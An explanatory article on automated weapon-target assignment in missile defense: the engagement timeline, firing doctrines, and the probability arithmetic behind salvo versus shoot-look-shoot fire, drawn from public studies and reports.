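# Automated weapon-target assignment and interceptor firing doctrine

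## The steps from detecting a missile to firing at it

Weapon-target assignment is the choice of which *interceptors* (defensive missiles) to fire at which *threats* (incoming missiles, drones or aircraft). Several threats that arrive close together are a *raid*, and a threat that gets through the defense is a *leaker*. Air and missile defense units leave much of the choice to *battle-management software*, which tracks threats, ranks them, assigns interceptors and schedules launches. The software works within a *firing doctrine*, the rules commanders set before an attack for how many interceptors to fire at each kind of threat and in what order.

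The two main ways of firing are the *salvo* and *shoot-look-shoot*. In a salvo, the defense fires two or more interceptors at one threat without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In shoot-look-shoot, it fires, checks the result, and fires again only if the threat survived. Shoot-look-shoot usually uses fewer interceptors but takes longer, so the choice depends largely on how much time the defense has.

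### One missile, from launch to interception

A ballistic missile burns its motors for the first minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc, so its flight time depends largely on its range. On the arc that takes the least energy, the calculated coasting time is about four minutes for a range of 300 kilometers, eight minutes for 1,000 and fifteen for 3,000. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defense (2020) classifies missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometers as short-range and those from 1,000 to 3,000 as medium-range.

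Intercontinental missiles have ranges of at least 5,500 kilometers. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives a flight time of about 40 minutes for the 11,000 kilometers from North Korea to Boston. The motors burn for three to five minutes (the boost phase), the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes (midcourse), and it falls through the atmosphere in under a minute (the terminal phase). Lamb, who chaired the report's study group, used about three minutes for boost and 30 seconds for the terminal phase in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026).

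A defender always has less time to respond than the missile spends in flight. In June 2025 Iran attacked Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar with what Fox News described as short- and medium-range ballistic missiles. The crews there operated Patriot, the U.S. Army's main ground-based defense against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (Altman, 2025) quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that such a crew has about 120 seconds to succeed or fail. For an intercontinental missile, the Heritage Foundation (2021) puts the time from detection to interception at "30 minutes or less", ideally with enough time left for a second try.

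**Detection** begins when infrared satellites pick up the exhaust plume or radars pick up the missile as it rises above their horizon. It produces a time, a place and a rough heading. For an intercontinental launch this takes less than a minute, according to the American Physical Society group, but a minute would be a quarter of a 300-kilometer missile's flight. A Patriot battery's own radar detects a missile only late in its flight. Herrera and Foltynova's *How the Patriot Air Defense System Works* gives the radar's range as 100 kilometers, and a warhead from a 1,000-kilometer missile, re-entering at about 3 kilometers a second, covers that in roughly half a minute. If that range is right, much of Caine's two minutes came from sensors elsewhere.

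**Tracking** estimates the path of the detected object. The radar sends a beam to the object's predicted position and uses each new echo to correct the estimate of its position and speed. For a missile already in a battery's view, calculating a usable path takes seconds. Radars can track an intercontinental warhead, on and off, for most of its midcourse flight.

**Classification** uses the track and the object's radar or infrared signature to label the object as, for example, an aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile. The U.S. Army distinguishes this from discrimination, which means telling a real warhead from a decoy or a spent rocket stage. Classifying a short-range missile close to a battery takes seconds. At intercontinental range, discrimination may never be completed, because a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in the vacuum of space. The kill vehicle, the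 part of the interceptor that hits the target, has its own infrared sensor, but it detects the objects only about a minute before impact and can resolve them only in the last few seconds. Air resistance eventually separates light decoys from heavy warheads, as the National Academies point out, but by then very little flight time remains.

**Impact prediction** extends the missile's track to the ground to estimate its impact point, with a margin of error, and its arrival time. The computation is nearly instant at any range. Its accuracy depends on the quality of the track, and a warhead that maneuvers on the way down makes the prediction unreliable. According to Army Times, Patriot's computer determines at this step whether the object seems likely to hit a protected area, such as a base or population center.

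**Threat evaluation** ranks threats by what they are likely to hit and how soon. It uses predicted impact points and arrival times, along with a list of the places the unit defends and a *value weight* for each, which measures how much that place counts. People enter the list and the weights beforehand. (Some methods instead put the weight on destroying a particular threat.) The result is a ranked list or a score per threat. *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework* (Truter, 2016) describes how software then uses the scores to look for the allocation of weapons that leaves the lowest weighted chance of the threats surviving.

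**Weapon-target assignment** uses the threat ranking to match the available interceptors to threats. *Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment*, a patent by Barnes assigned to the defense company Raytheon, describes one way a program can do this. The program starts from two tables. One ranks target types by priority within each zone of the defended area, and the other lists the weapons for each target type in order of effectiveness. The program takes the highest-priority target, picks the most effective available weapon, and runs a trial intercept calculation to check whether the weapon and target can reach the same point at the same moment. If they can't, it tries the next weapon on the list, and if none works, it alerts the operator. Barnes designed this to fix a weakness in the older method, which handled targets one at a time and recommended whichever weapon could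 reach the target soonest, even if it had virtually no chance of destroying it.

Public sources give no separate timings for ranking and pairing. At short and medium range, both steps have to fit in the time the Al Udeid crews had for complex decisions, which Caine said was "only seconds." An intercontinental attack allows minutes.

**Launch scheduling** sets a firing time for each pair. The *battlespace*, the stretch of time and distance in which the defense can engage the threat, limits that time. Its lower edge is the keep-out altitude, the height above a defended place at which an interception still prevents the damage the attacker wants. Suppose a warhead will pass that height in 60 seconds, the interceptor needs 20 seconds to climb there, and the launcher needs 9 seconds to ready a missile (Herrera and Foltynova give "less than 9"). The order has to go out within 31 seconds, including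 the time the earlier steps take. At intercontinental range the schedule runs in minutes, and the National Academies note that intercepting earlier in midcourse widens the battlespace enough to add chances to shoot.

**Guidance** begins at launch. According to Lockheed Martin, which makes the PAC-3 interceptor that Patriot fires, the missile steers with control fins toward a predicted intercept point, locks on to the target with its own seeker, and makes a last correction with small thrusters before the collision. The ground radar exchanges data with the missile during the flight. The inputs are the predicted point and the updates, and the output is a hit or a miss. For a shorter-range defense, the flight lasts tens of seconds. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system deployed to protect the continental United States from intercontinental missiles, accelerates its kill vehicles to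 about 7.2 kilometers a second, and at that speed they take about seven minutes to travel 3,000 kilometers.

An interceptor's *single-shot kill probability*, p, is the chance that it destroys the threat it is fired at. Wilkening's *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (2000) separates p from the probability that the defense detects, tracks and classifies the warhead. The distinction matters because even a perfect interceptor cannot stop a warhead if it is fired at a decoy.

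**Kill assessment** is the judgment, from sensor data, of whether the interceptor destroyed its threat. If the threat appears to have survived and there is still time and space to engage it, it goes back to the assignment step. Against a short-range missile, there may be no time left for another shot. Against an intercontinental missile, there may be enough time but no reliable assessment. The midcourse system relies partly on 22 sets of simple infrared detectors on commercial satellites, which register the flash of a collision. The American Physical Society group doubts that these detectors could distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed piece of booster. The group adds that nobody has ever tested the midcourse system in shoot-look-shoot mode.

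### Three decisions inside one launch order

An order to fire two PAC-3s at a track combines decisions about whether to engage the threat, how many interceptors to fire, and which ones to use. A person who approves the order may have considered only one of these decisions. People and software also make them at different times.

| Decision | Settled before the attack | Worked out during the attack |
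|---|---|---|
| Whether to engage | List of defended places, protection levels, rules of engagement | Identity of the object, predicted impact point, a person's approval or veto |
| How many interceptors | Firing doctrine | Departures from it when time or interceptors run short |
| Which interceptors | Launcher positions, value weights, tables pairing interceptor types with threat types | Which launchers are ready and can reach the threat in time |

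*Whether to engage* depends on a list that commanders draw up in advance. Under U.S. Army doctrine, they nominate important places and forces and rank them by three criteria: how much the campaign depends on each, how easily an attack could damage it and how long repair would take, and how likely the enemy is to strike it. Because there are never enough batteries to protect them all, only some go on the defended asset list. The joint force commander sets a level of protection for each of these. For ballistic missile defense, the levels run from 0, which means no active defense and an accepted risk, to 4, a nearly leak-proof defense by two layers of systems working together. The rankings change during the campaign. For example, a port that is one of two ways into the theater in the first week matters much less once ten others are open.

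The remaining steps during the attack are to establish that the object is hostile and headed for something on the list, and then to authorize fire. In *semi-automatic mode*, the software recommends an engagement and a person must approve it. In *automatic mode*, the software engages any threat that meets its preset criteria unless a person stops it. The patent by Barnes describes an automatic mode for surface-to-air missiles in which the program creates a pending engagement, waits for a set delay, and sends the engage command if the operator has done nothing.

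Firing doctrine determines how many interceptors to fire. The U.S. Army bases the choice on the priority of the defended place and the number of interceptors relative to attackers, and gives leakage below 10 percent as an example of a design goal. Besides the salvo and shoot-look-shoot, its manual lists two other methods. In ripple fire, interceptors are launched at preset intervals. For instance, one may meet a ballistic missile high up, before it is likely to maneuver, and another may meet it lower down. In "shoot-new target-shoot," the gunner fires once at a threat and moves to another without checking the result. This method is mainly for small missiles like Stinger under heavy attack.

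The firing doctrine is a default that can change with the situation. A Patriot battery may plan a two-shot ripple against one missile in a large raid, then cancel the second shot to use the interceptor against a more important threat. The Army's longer-range Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) may use shoot-look-shoot but turn the first or last shot into a salvo or ripple if the timeline requires it.

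*Which interceptors to use* depends most on conditions at the time, because nobody knows beforehand which launchers will be loaded and within reach. The decision is also growing, as Trevithick reported in *The Days Of Army Air Defense Systems Firing Just One Type Of Interceptor...* (October 2026) that the Army is pursuing an increasingly varied set of interceptors for its existing launchers. A crew with one kind of missile per launcher mostly has to pick a launcher, but with several kinds on hand it also has to decide whether a cheap interceptor will do.

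### Why software took over the work

The most obvious reason to automate intercept calculations is that the crews defending Al Udeid had only two minutes. Roughly 44 American soldiers with two Patriot batteries defended the base alongside Qatari crews, and in Caine's account the person at the controls was a lieutenant of 25 or 26. Someone in that seat can approve or stop an engagement in two minutes, but can't work out intercept points for a dozen missiles by hand.

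Raids are designed to make this worse. The U.S. Army expects enemies to launch more missiles at a defense than it can engage, and to mix types so that cruise missiles come in from one side while ballistic missiles occupy the radar on another. *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Resource Management* (Smouse, Liu and Sylvester, 2020) notes that a ballistic missile raid from a single launch area can exceed what one ship can handle. Several ships can divide the missiles among them, but without coordination they track the same missiles twice and may fire at them twice. The missiles arrive too close together for people to coordinate by talking to each other. The ships also have to divide the missiles early, when little is known about each one's type or destination, and then keep to those assignments, because moving a missile to another ship midway could wreck the fire-control process on both.

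Radar capacity is a less obvious limit. One radar may have to search the sky, update existing tracks, examine suspicious objects and communicate with interceptors in flight, all with the same limited time and energy. Smouse and colleagues describe a scheduler that places jobs that must happen at a set time, such as track updates, and fills the gaps with search. When two of these fixed jobs overlap, the lower-priority one goes back to the queue. Firing another interceptor can therefore use up radar time as well as a missile, and choices about how to divide that time come up far too often for a person to make each one.

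The stock of interceptors also limits how many the defense can fire at each threat. The midcourse system has 44, at about $70 million each. The American Physical Society group expects the defense to fire four or five at every object it cannot rule out as a warhead, so 44 would be enough for eight to eleven objects, including decoys. Shorter-range interceptors are scarce too. Tucker (2026), in *US doesn’t have enough interceptors for war with China*, reported in August 2026 that the Iran war and years of neglect had greatly reduced American supplies of key missiles. The same week, Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*, described the agreements meant to rebuild them. Until the new missiles arrive, firing extra interceptors at one threat leaves fewer for the next raid.

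## How many interceptors one threat needs

Any interceptor can fail, so a defense often fires more than one at a threat it can't afford to let through. The standard calculation starts from p, the single-shot kill probability. One interceptor fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose the shots are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the odds of another. Then two interceptors both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n interceptors all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The threat survives only if all of them fail, so the chance that n interceptors destroy it is

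1 − (1 − p)^n

To stop a whole raid, the defense has to succeed against every threat in it. If W threats arrive, each draws n interceptors, and the outcomes are again independent, the chance that none gets through is

[1 − (1 − p)^n]^W

With p = 0.7 and a raid of ten, the two formulas give:

| Interceptors per threat | Chance of destroying one threat | Chance of destroying all ten | Interceptors fired |
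|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 3% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 39% | 20 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 76% | 30 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 92% | 40 |

If each interceptor independently has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, a second interceptor raises the chance of stopping a single threat by 21 percentage points, a third by about six and a fourth by about two. Firing two at each of ten threats leaves a 61 percent chance that at least one gets through, although the average number of leakers is only 0.9. Whether the average or the chance of stopping all ten matters more depends largely on what the threats carry, since a base may survive one conventional warhead, but one nuclear warhead could destroy a city.

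Because of diminishing returns, spreading the shots evenly helps keep down the average number of threats that get through. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (2026) proves this for a defense with fewer interceptors than threats. Its formulas imply that if 18 interceptors with p = 0.9 are each fired at a different one of 20 threats, 3.8 threats get through on average. If each interceptor goes to a threat picked at random, the average rises to about 8.7.

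### Working back from an objective

Planners usually need the calculation in reverse: given what the defense has to achieve, how many interceptors does it take? Wilkening's model answers this for salvo fire, which he calls barrage fire. (He also treats firing again after a look, which needs separate arithmetic.)

The objective is P(0), the probability that no warhead gets through. Wilkening uses 0.8 for a small attack on the United States. For allied cities he suggests 0.5, which is harder than it looks because it covers an enemy's entire arsenal of perhaps 50 to 200 missiles over a whole war. Official goals need some translation into this form. The Pentagon wanted 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of an attack. Read as a 0.95 chance that at most one of 20 warheads leaks, this works out to a chance of about 0.69 that none does. (Wilkening gives 0.67, probably from rounding.)

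To reach P(0) against W warheads, the defense must destroy each one with probability K = P(0)^(1/W). For ten warheads and an objective of 0.8, K is 0.978.

Wilkening then splits K into a part that all the interceptors share and a part that belongs to each shot:

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

Despite its name, P(track) covers more than tracking. It is the product of three probabilities: that the sensors detect the warhead and track it well enough to fire, that the defense classifies it as a warhead, and that the command system works and gets the data to the interceptors. The bracket is the salvo formula from above. Rearranged to find n, the equation becomes

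n = ln(1 − K / P(track)) / ln(1 − p)

The total number of interceptors is n multiplied by W\*, the number of objects that the defense takes for warheads.

For ten warheads without decoys, an objective of 0.8, P(track) = 0.99 and p = 0.7, K / P(track) is 0.988, so the interceptors fired at a given warhead may all fail only 1.2 percent of the time. The formula gives n = 3.66, which rounds up to four per warhead, or 40 in all. Wilkening also allows some warheads to be assigned four interceptors and others three, but warns that the fractional answer is then only approximate. With such a split, 37 interceptors fall just short, at 0.79, and 38 are enough.

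Wilkening applied the model to two planned American defenses, one with 20 interceptors and one with 100, against ten warheads. With 20, the defense can fire two at each warhead, so p has to exceed about 0.92. With 100, it could fire ten at each, but he caps the number at four because the radar has to track every interceptor in flight, a later interceptor's seeker may mistake an earlier interceptor for the target, and a commander will want to keep some back for a second attack. With four per warhead, p has to exceed about 0.70. Both thresholds assume P(track) is above 0.985.

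### Failures that a whole salvo shares

The probability of destroying a threat cannot exceed P(track), the probability that the shared steps work. If P(track) is 0.95 and p is 0.7, two interceptors destroy a threat with probability 0.865, three with 0.924, four with 0.942 and six with 0.949. Adding interceptors doesn't help if the defense has labeled the warhead a decoy, because it fires none at it, or if the track is wrong, because they all go to the wrong place.

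In Wilkening's ten-warhead example, the defense cannot meet its objective if P(track) is below 0.978, however good the interceptor is. The number of interceptors needed rises quickly as P(track) nears that limit. With p = 0.7, it is four per warhead at a P(track) of 0.99 and six at 0.98.

Interceptors can also share a defect, in which case firing four may do little more than firing one. *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014) gives two examples from the midcourse system. In one kill vehicle design, vibration from the thrusters upset the guidance unit and caused a test failure. An earlier test of the same design had failed because workers left out a small part during manufacture, so the design flaw stayed hidden. A battery problem common to all the interceptors appeared only when a later test imposed harsher conditions.

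Shots in a salvo can also affect one another. Wilkening notes that a near miss may knock the warhead off course or change how it looks to a sensor, improving or worsening the next interceptor's odds. An interceptor may also break up an empty fuel tank, leaving the warhead intact among new fragments.

In November 2017 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia fired five interceptors at a Houthi missile heading for Riyadh's airport. According to the American Physical Society group, the warhead flew over them and exploded there. If p was 0.7 and the shots were independent, five misses should happen about once in 400 salvos, so a shared failure is plausible. But if p was 0.2, five independent misses would happen about a third of the time. One engagement isn't enough to tell whether the interceptors shared a failure or p was low.

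It also matters how much of the raid a shared fault affects. Take ten threats, four interceptors at each, p = 0.7 and a 5 percent chance of a shared fault:

| | Fault strikes each threat separately | One fault strikes the whole raid |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A warhead mistaken for a decoy | Failure of the command system |
| Chance that none gets through | 55% | 88% |
| Chance that all ten get through | Practically zero | 5% |
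| Average number of leakers | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The raid-wide fault looks better on the no-leaker objective but is far worse in the worst case. Wilkening's equation doesn't make this distinction. It includes the reliability of the command system in K and raises K to the power W, which treats failures as independent from one warhead to the next. This is reasonable for classification errors but too pessimistic about raid-wide ones when the objective is to stop every warhead. If the whole 5 percent were raid-wide, four interceptors per warhead would meet the 0.8 objective that his formula rules out. The formula also doesn't show the 5 percent chance that the whole defense fails. A design defect can be worse, because it may remain in the stockpile through the next raid.

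A second defensive system with its own sensors and a different interceptor can raise the maximum probability of stopping a warhead. If each of two layers stops a warhead with probability 0.97, only 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 percent, of warheads get past both, and the pair could stop all 100 of 100 warheads about nine times in ten. This requires that the layers do not fail for the same reason, and Wilkening concedes that there are few ways to test this under realistic wartime conditions. In his example of a two-layer defense against 100 warheads, shared failures have to stay below about 0.1 percent for the numbers to hold.

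### Where the value of p comes from

*Surface-to-Air Guided Missile Systems* (1961), from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, derives the salvo formula with p as the product of two numbers: the chance that the missile works and the chance that a working missile kills. For a missile that explodes near its target, the second number depends on how far the missile tends to miss and how far its warhead reaches. Under simple assumptions it equals c² / (c² + σ²), where σ measures the spread of the miss distances and c the reach of the warhead. If c is twice σ, the chance is 0.8. If σ then doubles, the chance drops to 0.5.

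A steady aiming error lowers the chance further, and it also makes the missiles' outcomes dependent, because every missile in the salvo may share it. Interceptors that destroy by collision, such as PAC-3, have almost no tolerance for a miss, so their p depends even more on guidance.

Flight tests are the obvious way to check how often interceptors work, but there have been few. By mid-2014 the midcourse system had made 17 intercept attempts. The Missile Defense Agency counted nine successes. Grego counted eight, because in one test the interceptor struck only a glancing blow, which the Pentagon's test director scored as "a hit, but not a kill." Scientific American's *We Can’t Count on Missile Defense to Defeat Incoming Nukes* reviewed 19 tests and found no basis for expecting the interceptors to work more than about half the time.

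The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance reconstructs President Trump's claim that the system works 97 percent of the time from six tests of the deployed interceptor types, five of which succeeded. At that rate, a single interceptor fails one time in six, and two both fail one time in 36 if the shots are independent. But at the usual 95 percent confidence level, five successes in six tests are compatible with any single-interceptor success probability p from about 0.36 to above 0.99. Two independent interceptors would then stop the warhead between 59 percent of the time and nearly always.

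The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time* used a kill probability of 0.4 to 0.5 per interceptor instead. With four interceptors fired at each missile, a single warhead gets through 6 to 13 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of five missiles gets through is 28 to 50 percent. The group called this a best case because it also assumes that interceptors fail independently.

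Outsiders can sometimes infer the p that officials have in mind. In 2010 the head of the Missile Defense Agency told Congress that the chance of stopping one missile was "well in the high 90s." Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) interpreted this as 97.5 percent with four interceptors, which requires a p of only about 0.60. Stopping all seven missiles in an attack with the same confidence would require a p of 0.75 with four interceptors per missile, or 0.93 with two. So one can infer little about a single interceptor from a high figure for the whole system without also knowing the number of shots and threats.

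Even a better-measured test value would not be the combat value. Developers script tests to collect engineering data, usually against a target whose type and path they know. Grego points out that an interceptor's p varies with the angle of approach, the time of day (which changes how warm the target looks), debris from the launch, and whether the warhead tumbles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's missiles broke apart and swerved by accident. Wilkening puts Patriot's p in that war at 0.09 to 0.25, or possibly lower, at a time when designers of newer systems were hoping for 0.80 to 0.85.

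Combat results don't give p directly either, because they usually come as the share of threats stopped. If a defense fires two interceptors at each threat and stops 91 percent of the threats, p is 0.7, not 0.91, assuming the shots are independent.

Simulation fills part of the gap. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, combines flight tests with computer models, which someone outside the program should first check and accredit. In *Missile Defense System*, its report on fiscal year 2025, the office wrote that adversaries were developing missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency could build targets and models to represent them. Tests and simulations had covered only a limited range of countermeasures and raid sizes. There was still no accredited Patriot model for the system-wide tests, and the office had no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance. Crews had by then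 used the system in Ukraine and at Al Udeid, so the office lacked the best evidence about Patriot's p.

### What an error in p costs

Opinions about p differ too much for the formulas to give a reliable number of interceptors. Nyland (1996), in *The ABM Treaty and National Ballistic Missile Defense Opportunities*, recalled Army field personnel saying that a p of 0.3 for an air defense system would exceed all expectations, while developers sometimes predicted more than 0.8. The table uses Wilkening's formula for ten warheads, an objective of 0.8 and P(track) = 0.99. The last column gives the result for a commander who planned on p = 0.7 and fired four interceptors at each warhead.

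| True p | Interceptors needed per warhead | Total for ten | Chance that none gets through with four each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 30 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 4 | 40 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 7 | 70 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 160 | 2% |

Overestimating p does more harm than underestimating it. If p is higher than planned, the commander wastes ten interceptors. If it's 0.5, the defense more likely than not lets at least one threat through, and preventing that takes well over Wilkening's limit of four interceptors. In that case buying more interceptors doesn't help, and the defense needs a better interceptor, a second layer or a less demanding objective.

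Nyland calculated how large an attack 100 interceptors could block completely with 95 percent confidence if the defense fires them all in salvos. The answer is 20 warheads with p = 0.7 and 12 with p = 0.5. He assumed no shared failures, so the real numbers would be lower.

### Decoys

A common objection to this kind of arithmetic is that it assumes the defender has already done the hardest part of the job, finding the warhead. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calls midcourse countermeasures an unsolved challenge despite decades of work. A formula that begins with ten warheads and a known p assumes that this problem has been solved.

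Wilkening's model partly accounts for decoys. Each sensor reading gives an object a score, and the defense treats any object scoring above a set threshold as a warhead. If the threshold is low, many decoys are treated as warheads and W\* grows. If it is high, some real warheads fall below it and get what he calls "a free ride," which lowers P(track).

A hypothetical attack of ten warheads and 30 decoys shows the tradeoff. At a low threshold, the defense recognizes 99 percent of the warheads but mistakes half of the decoys for warheads. It then has about 25 targets and needs 100 interceptors to fire four at each. If each interceptor's kill probability p is 0.7 and nothing else goes wrong, the chance of stopping every warhead is 83 percent. At a higher threshold, the defense recognizes 95 percent of the warheads and mistakes only a tenth of the decoys for warheads. It needs only 50 interceptors,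 but its chance of stopping every warhead cannot exceed 60 percent.

Other countermeasures, such as jamming and radar-evading shapes, lower P(track). An attacker can also lower p by cooling a warhead so that a heat-seeking interceptor can't lock on, or by hiding it inside a large balloon so that the interceptor strikes the wrong spot.

His main result overstates how many decoys the defense could handle. He concludes that 100 interceptors, with p above 0.7 and four shots per object, could block ten warheads accompanied by an average of 2.5 indistinguishable decoys each. But at four shots per object, 100 interceptors cover only 25 objects, which is ten warheads and 15 decoys, or 1.5 decoys per warhead.

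The model's larger weakness is that it includes decoys but has no values for them. Wilkening calls discrimination probably the greatest technical challenge for missile defense and puts a definitive assessment of countermeasures outside his paper's scope. Tests have not supplied the values. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys* (2019), the decoys in midcourse tests looked very different from the warhead to the kill vehicle's sensor, and the testers gave the kill vehicle information about those differences in advance. The *GMD test table* lists a later test in which two interceptors were launched less than a minute apart and the second, as planned, struck an object other than the warhead. Neither kind of test measures how often the defense would pick out the warhead among decoys built to resemble it.

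## Salvo fire and shoot-look-shoot

The salvo formula assumes that the defense fires every interceptor before it sees the result of any shot. Some interceptors therefore go to threats that another interceptor destroys first. Looking between shots avoids much of that waste, as long as there is time to look and the kill assessment is correct.

With ten threats and p = 0.7 again, firing a salvo of two at each threat uses 20 interceptors and lets through 0.9 threats on average, or 9 percent. With shoot-look-shoot, the defense first fires one interceptor at each threat, ten in all, which leaves three threats on average. After the look, it fires one more at each survivor, and again 0.9 threats get through on average. The chance of stopping all ten is also the same, 39 percent, but shoot-look-shoot uses 13 interceptors on average instead of 20.

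The defense needs 15 interceptors or fewer in about 95 percent of raids but more than 13 interceptors in 35 percent of them, so a stock sized to the average would often run short.

The saving grows with p, because the plan uses 2 − p interceptors per threat on average. In their review *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, Glazebrook and Washburn (2004) give the example of p = 0.9, where a 0.99 chance of a kill takes 1.1 interceptors on average instead of two. With p = 0.3, the average would be 1.7, so looking saves far fewer interceptors when most of them miss.

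A commander can also use the saved interceptors to improve protection. Suppose the defense has 20 interceptors, fires one at each of the ten threats, checks which survived, and spreads the remaining ten over the survivors. If three survive, it fires four at one and three at each of the others. The chance of stopping the whole raid rises from 39 to 87 percent, and the average number of leakers falls from 0.9 to 0.16, but no interceptors are left for a second raid.

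### Small salvos first

Suppose a commander will spend up to three interceptors on a threat and has time for one look. "One, then two" and "two, then one" both destroy the threat with probability 0.973, because it has to survive three interceptors either way. But they use different numbers on average:

- One, then two: 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 interceptors
- Two, then one: 2 + 0.09 × 1 = 2.09 interceptors

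The defense should fire single shots first and save salvos for the threats that survive, because the second interceptor in a salvo adds less to the kill probability than the first. If one interceptor has a 0.7 probability of a kill and a salvo of two has 0.91, single shots use an average of 1.43 interceptors per kill (1 / 0.7) and salvos use 2.2 (2 / 0.91).

Glazebrook and Washburn prove a general version of this. For a single target, with a look after every shot, the average cost is lowest when the shooter fires interceptors in increasing order of cost divided by kill probability. If one interceptor costs $1 million and has a kill probability of 0.5, and another costs $4 million and has a kill probability of 0.8, firing the cheaper one first costs $3 million on average, while firing the more expensive one first costs $4.2 million. Both orders destroy the target 90 percent of the time. The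 proof assumes that there is time for every shot, whatever the order.

Atkinson and Kress's *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* extends the idea to a whole attack. Identical threats arrive one at a time, and the defender doesn't know how many will come. The defender has a fixed stock of interceptors, each with the same independent p, and can fire up to K salvos at each threat, with a look after each. Each look correctly shows what the interceptors did. The defender uses the same sequence of salvos against every threat, and Atkinson and Kress judge a sequence by the average number of leakers and of interceptors used.

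If the stock is large enough, the leak rate depends only on N, the most interceptors the defender will fire at one threat. The sequence determines how many of them it actually uses. For a given N, Atkinson and Kress prove that the best sequence uses every available round and that its salvos never get smaller. When N is greater than K, single shots in every round but the last are best exactly when

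p ≥ (N − K − 1) / (N − K)

With five interceptors available per threat and two rounds of fire, a defender can fire one and then four if it misses, or two and then three if both miss. Firing one first uses fewer interceptors on average when the single-shot kill probability p is above two-thirds. At p = 0.7, it uses 2.2 on average, compared with 2.27 for firing two first. At p = 0.6, it uses 2.6, compared with 2.48, because more threats survive the first shot and require the salvo of four.

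The table shows the average number of interceptors per threat for several sequences.

| Most interceptors fired | Sequence | Average at p = 0.7 | Average at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All at once | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Two, then one | 2.09 | 2.01 |
| 3 | One, then two | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | One, one, one | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 5 | All at once | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | One, then four | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | One, one, three | 1.57 | 1.13 |

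Most of the saving in interceptors comes from the first look. At p = 0.7 and N = 5, it saves 2.8 interceptors per threat, and the second look saves only 0.63 more. Atkinson and Kress conclude that a defender should invest in radar and command systems good enough for one look, but that paying for further looks may not be worthwhile.

Their advice is different when the attack is so large that the defense will run out of interceptors. The defender should then never fire more than one interceptor per salvo. With 100 interceptors and p = 0.7, single shots destroy 70 threats on average, while salvos of two destroy 45.5 because the defense can engage only 50 threats. Shoot-look-shoot also destroys 70 on average, from about 77 threats engaged, so looking affects only which threats the defense stops.

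An earlier study for the U.S. Navy, *VLS Missile Mix, Firing Policy, and Deterrence Against Red Salvos* (Atkinson, Kress and Salmeron-Medrano, 2021), looked for the cheapest firing sequence that reaches a set probability of destroying a single threat. Interceptors and strike missiles share a fixed number of launch cells on a warship, so each interceptor carried displaces a strike missile. With one type of interceptor and a constant p, the study also found that salvo sizes never decrease, and that above a certain p the best sequence is single shots until the last salvo.

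They also found that a lower p raises the total number of interceptors needed but does not change the ideal share in each salvo, which depends only on the number of rounds and the required kill probability. For two rounds and a required probability of 0.99, the shares are about 31 percent in the first salvo and 69 percent in the second. This is consistent with the threshold on p because the ideal shares assume that interceptors are divisible. With only three or four whole interceptors, the best split depends heavily on rounding.

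The fuller model includes several types of interceptor, a p that changes with range, and the time needed for kill assessment. The best sequences found usually had salvos that grew or stayed the same size, but this is a numerical result from a method that does not guarantee optimal sequences.

### A different plan for each number of survivors

A fixed sequence like "one, then two" is easy to write into a firing doctrine, but if the whole raid arrives at once, the defense can do better by choosing the second salvo after it sees how many threats are left. Washburn (2002) points out in *Notes on Firing Theory* that the best plan is then a long list of conditional instructions, such as firing four interceptors in the second round if four attackers survive and six if three survive.

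Checking every possible plan would take far too long, so the standard method, dynamic programming, works backward from the last round. It needs only three numbers at any moment: the rounds, interceptors and threats that remain. Call the best chance of stopping every threat F(j, m, n), with j rounds, m interceptors and n threats remaining. In the last round, the defense fires everything it has left, as evenly as possible. For earlier rounds,

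F(j + 1, m, n) = the maximum over u of the average of F(j, m − u, X)

where u is the number of interceptors fired now and X is the random number of threats that survive them.

Suppose a defense has four interceptors and two rounds of fire against two threats, and each interceptor has a kill probability of p = 0.7. If it fires one interceptor at each threat in the first round, it destroys both with probability 0.49. One threat survives with probability 0.42, and the two remaining interceptors destroy it with probability 0.91. Both survive with probability 0.09, and firing one remaining interceptor at each destroys both with probability 0.49. The total probability of destroying both threats is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.49 = 0.916. The defense should therefore start by firing one interceptor at each threat, since firing one or three in total in the first round gives 0.872 and firing all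 four gives 0.828.

Soland (1987), in *Optimal Terminal Defense Tactics When Several Sequential Engagements are Possible*, found the tactics that minimize the expected fraction of the target destroyed when the defense can look between several engagements. He assumed that the warheads arrive simultaneously, so the defense knows how many there are. The best salvo depends on the numbers of warheads, interceptors and engagements left. He also extended the model to find the smallest stock of interceptors that gives a desired level of protection.

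Glazebrook and Washburn analyze a version in which each leaker has some chance of destroying the defended base. As long as there are enough interceptors, the defense fires at least one at every survivor in every round. It holds some back until the last round to avoid wasting them on dead threats. They also let p vary between rounds.

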